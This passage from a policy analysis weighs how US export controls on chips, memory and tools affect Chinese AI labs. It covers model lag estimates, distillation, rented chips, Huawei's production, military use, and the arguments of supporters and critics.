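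The gap may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says that the November 2026 rule on rented chips, the memory shortage and American efforts to prevent copying could widen it to nine months.

Chinese executives have said much the same. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that the restrictions would slow the training of its Hunyuan models and delay updates. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These statements are some evidence that the controls work, because companies rarely like to tell investors that their products will be late. But a company can also cite a shortage to excuse a disappointing model or to seek state support.

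Other Chinese executives have been more confident. In June, Tang Jie of the developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model before early 2027, sooner than Elon Musk had predicted. Ahmed writes that Z.ai has since reportedly delayed releases.

### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips

A 16-fold gap in computing power sounds incompatible with a seven-month gap in models. Part of the explanation is that each step forward in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer with far fewer chips falls only some steps behind. The IFP calculates that a 16-fold disadvantage should put Chinese labs about 13 months behind. If the same relationship holds at other ratios:

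months behind = 13 × log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(16)

Each doubling of the American advantage then adds about three and a quarter months, so a fourfold advantage adds six and a half months and a 32-fold advantage adds about 16.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the controls' effect. If the ratio of computing power matched the 7.5-to-1 ratio of investment, the expected lag would be about nine and a half months instead of 13, so the controls would account for about three and a half months of the lag. That estimate is probably too low, because Chinese companies might have invested more if they could have bought the best chips. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also attributes the shortage to both export controls and limited capital.

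Distillation explains much of the difference between 13 months and seven. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than finding out how to produce them. The IFP estimates this recovers about six and a half months, though it has little direct evidence. Anthropic alleged in September that Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic says new safeguards, such as hiding the models' reasoning, have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent. Anyone who pays for a coding model can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, so the safeguards may do less to stop distillers from copying programming skills.

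Labs that follow the leaders also save money in other ways. Training tasks and specialised data that an American lab buys at a high price often go on sale to others for much less months later, and researchers can read about methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk suspects that these advantages together are worth more than six and a half months.

Efficient design helps Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have. DeepSeek's V4 has up to a trillion weights, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Most such methods spread quickly to American labs, which can test many more ideas. So efficiency helps explain how Chinese companies build good models with few chips, but it is a weaker explanation of why the gap with American companies is small.

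Rented chips matter for training because they are often newer than anything a Chinese lab can buy at home. The IFP thinks rented and smuggled chips together supply more than two-fifths of China's computing power. If the November rule and stricter policing removed all of these chips, the formula suggests that Chinese models would fall nearly three months further behind.

### Where the shortage shows

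A lab can produce an impressive model by putting most of its good chips into one big training run, but it then has fewer left for the experiments it uses to decide what to try next. A lab with more chips can test ten designs at once and drop nine. ChinaTalk guesses that all Chinese labs together use about 50 million H100-hours a year on research experiments, the equivalent of about 5,700 H100s running nonstop.

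Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its planned R2 model on Ascend processors, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. ByteDance and Tencent have said they would use Huawei's chips to run models and save their Nvidia chips for training.

AI companies also need chips to serve customers, and China has both fewer chips and a smaller AI business. Its six leading AI companies together bring in about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. This is poor evidence about the controls, because revenue is also weak for other reasons, including low prices and models being given away. A chip shortage is more dangerous for small developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which lose money and need new models to attract investors, than for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have other income and large stocks of Nvidia chips.

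### Military use

The first official aim of the controls was to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces, but there is almost no public evidence on whether the controls have done this. Chan told Congress that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted to use AI, but that doesn't show how many chips they have. ChinaTalk estimated 45,000 H100-equivalents for surveillance, military-related and industrial systems combined, and said it trusted this number the least of its estimates.

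If that guess is even roughly right, the controls could hardly leave the army short of chips. Huawei will make almost 20 times that many H100-equivalents in 2026, and the state can decide who gets them first. The controls might still make military AI worse by holding back the models it draws on, but no public study has measured such an effect.

Supercomputers, which governments use to simulate weapons, are easier to observe. The October 2022 rules restricted exports for use in them but did not stop China from building LineShine, which topped the November 2026 list of the world's fastest. The ranking does not show whether weapons designers use LineShine or how much sooner China could have built such a machine without the rules.

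### The case that the controls work

The best evidence that the controls have slowed China comes from hardware. Huawei's chips became weaker when it had to rely on SMIC, SMIC cannot match TSMC's density without EUV machines, and CXMT has been unable to supply enough HBM. The controls apply to each of these parts of the supply chain. Chinese customers are willing to pay much higher prices for Huawei's chips, so a lack of money cannot fully explain these problems. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it much harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete.

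The strongest reply is that this evidence shows a slower chip industry, while the policy is meant to slow AI. A country that stays seven months behind its rival gets nearly everything the rival has, a little later. Supporters of the controls can answer that the lag would be longer without distillation and rented chips, which American companies and officials have begun to restrict. If the supporters are right, the lag should grow noticeably during 2027.

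### Do the controls speed up Chinese industry?

Critics think the controls gave Huawei customers with no better choice, which subsidies could not do. Huawei expects its revenue from AI processors to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and it can spend that money on its next designs. Large customers also find faults in its software and help to fix them. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's chips before releasing the model in April and did not give Nvidia the same early access. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argues that the restrictions sped up the development of both Chinese chips and the efficient open models that run on them. A Huawei executive went further in 2025 and claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

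Huawei's own production figures contradict the executive, but the argument about incentives is sound.

The best answer is that Beijing would have created demand for Chinese chips even without the controls, and is now doing so. It has effectively blocked imports of the H200, and two sources told Reuters that it had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The Institute for Progress therefore expects that selling more American chips would add to China's computing power and do little to slow its drive for self-sufficiency.

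The case that the controls have slowed China is stronger for tools and memory than for AI chips. Selling SMIC an EUV machine would have let it make much better processors immediately, regardless of the effect on Chinese toolmakers' sales. For AI chips, the answer depends on how much Beijing would have restricted purchases from Nvidia if Washington had never restricted Nvidia's sales. Beijing's import restrictions came after three years of American controls and may partly be a response to them.

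### Leaks and reversals

Other critics argue that the controls could have worked but Washington applied them badly. Rented and smuggled chips make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total. BIS announced its main HBM limits only after Chinese companies had stockpiled enough memory for one to two million Ascend processors, and TSMC supplied the dies for many of those processors. Washington also banned the H20, then allowed it again within months. Supporters of strict controls cite these facts to demand better enforcement, while opponents of any controls cite them to argue that enforcement will never be good enough.

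Leaky export controls can still keep China well behind in total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply it, the memory would cost over $40 billion and Huawei would still make only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. But such controls do much less to stop a single lab from getting enough chips for one good model.

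### Facts and time horizons

Better information could settle some of these disagreements. BIS will learn more about rented chips from the licence applications due by February 2027. CXMT's yields will show whether the memory shortage is temporary, and American labs' new safeguards against distillation will show how much Chinese models rely on it.

Even if everyone accepted the same numbers, they would still disagree about whether the controls were worthwhile. Suppose the controls keep Huawei far behind until 2030 but also cause China to build a complete chip industry by 2040, five years earlier than it otherwise would. Someone who expects AI to transform military power before 2030 would think the controls worthwhile, but someone who expects the change to take decades would not, because China would gain a lasting industry and the United States only a few years' lead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI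 Laurel* warns against declaring victory early in a contest of uncertain length. It also notes that if present trends continue, training one frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030, which would make a shortage more damaging.

Supporters also do not agree on how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer.
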